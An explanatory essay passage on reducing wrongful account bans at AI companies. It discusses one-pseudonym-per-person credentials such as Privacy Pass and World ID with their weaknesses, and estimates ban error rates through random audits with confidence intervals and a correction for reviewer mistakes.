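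Giving each person one pseudonym would reduce errors that come from guessing which accounts belong to the same person. Twelve colleagues who share a company card would have twelve pseudonyms, so the shared card would no longer be a reason to suspect that one person ran all twelve accounts. The AI company would also hold no passport photos that could leak.

Simpler systems of this kind are already in use. Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare began supporting in 2017, gives a person who solves one "prove you're human" puzzle several anonymous tokens to use in place of later puzzles. Apple built a similar system into iPhones in 2022. World ID, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans irises to give each person one credential.

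The biggest weakness is that people can lend or sell their credentials. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that traders in China were buying World ID credentials registered by people in poorer countries. At a hypothetical rental price of $30 each, credentials for 20,000 accounts would cost $600,000, compared with about $5,200 for the same number of American phone verifications. That cost would stop most spammers, but a large laboratory could still pay it.

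Issuers can also exclude people. A government might refuse a credential to a dissident, and someone with no documents may be unable to get one, just as they can't pass a passport check. Accepting several issuers helps these people, but someone who gets a credential from each of five issuers can open five accounts.

Lost phones create a similar conflict. If Maria loses her phone and the issuer gives her a new secret, she gets a new pseudonym. A banned user could get one the same way by pretending to lose a phone. If the issuer refuses to replace her secret, she is locked out of every service that requires the credential. Limiting replacements, perhaps to one every two years, would be a tolerable compromise.

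A working credential, like an identity check, would make wrongful bans harder to escape, so companies that adopt one should let most bans expire. The credential protects Maria's anonymity only if nothing else reveals her name to the company, as paying with her own card would.

### Auditing a random sample of bans

Nobody can judge these designs properly without knowing how often bans are wrong, and a random audit is the way to find out.

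If reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 50 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.8% to 6.5%. For the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, that would mean about 430,000 to 740,000 wrongful bans. Based on the appeal figures alone, the number could be anywhere from 42,000 to about 11 million. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of bans, so a company with ten times as many bans wouldn't need a larger audit.

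The overall error rate can still be low when the rate for some groups is high. If 20 of the 1,000 bans came from Kenya and one was wrong, the Kenyan estimate would also be 5%, but its interval would run from about 1% to 24%. To compare countries, the company should draw a separate sample from each. Reviewing a thousand bans from each of 20 countries, at ten minutes a case, would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly four full-time reviewers for six months. The company should also sample each type of signal and violation separately, because the error rate could be low for free-trial fraud but very high for suspected distillation.

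Reviewers make mistakes too, but the company can measure and correct for them. Let *d* be the share of wrongful bans that reviewers recognise, *f* the share of correct bans that they mistakenly call wrong, and *m* the share of the sample that they call wrong. The true share of wrongful bans is then

*(m − f) / (d − f)*

If reviewers recognise 90% of wrongful bans, misjudge 2% of correct ones and call 6.4% of the bans wrong, the true share of wrongful bans is 5%. To estimate *d* and *f*, the company can mix in cases whose answers it already knows. OpenAI could use the accounts it admitted suspending by mistake on 5 June, though these would test reviewers only on that kind of fault. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, or what the detector concluded.

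Facebook's audits of its fake-account detector show that the method is practical for a very large service. Anthropic evidently measures errors in its request classifiers, since it has reported reductions of 85% and 60%. But readers can't tell how common errors still are without the starting rates, and Anthropic hasn't published an equivalent figure for bans.

An audit can intrude on users' privacy, because reviewers may have to read the chats of people who never asked for a review. Reviewers could check the account-level signals first and open the chats only if the case is still unclear. Publishing the results could also help abusers, especially if the results show exactly which signals lead to bans. Grouping the signals into broad categories such as "payment" and "network", and publishing after a six-month delay, would give abusers much less information while still showing legitimate users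 which kinds of checks go wrong most often.
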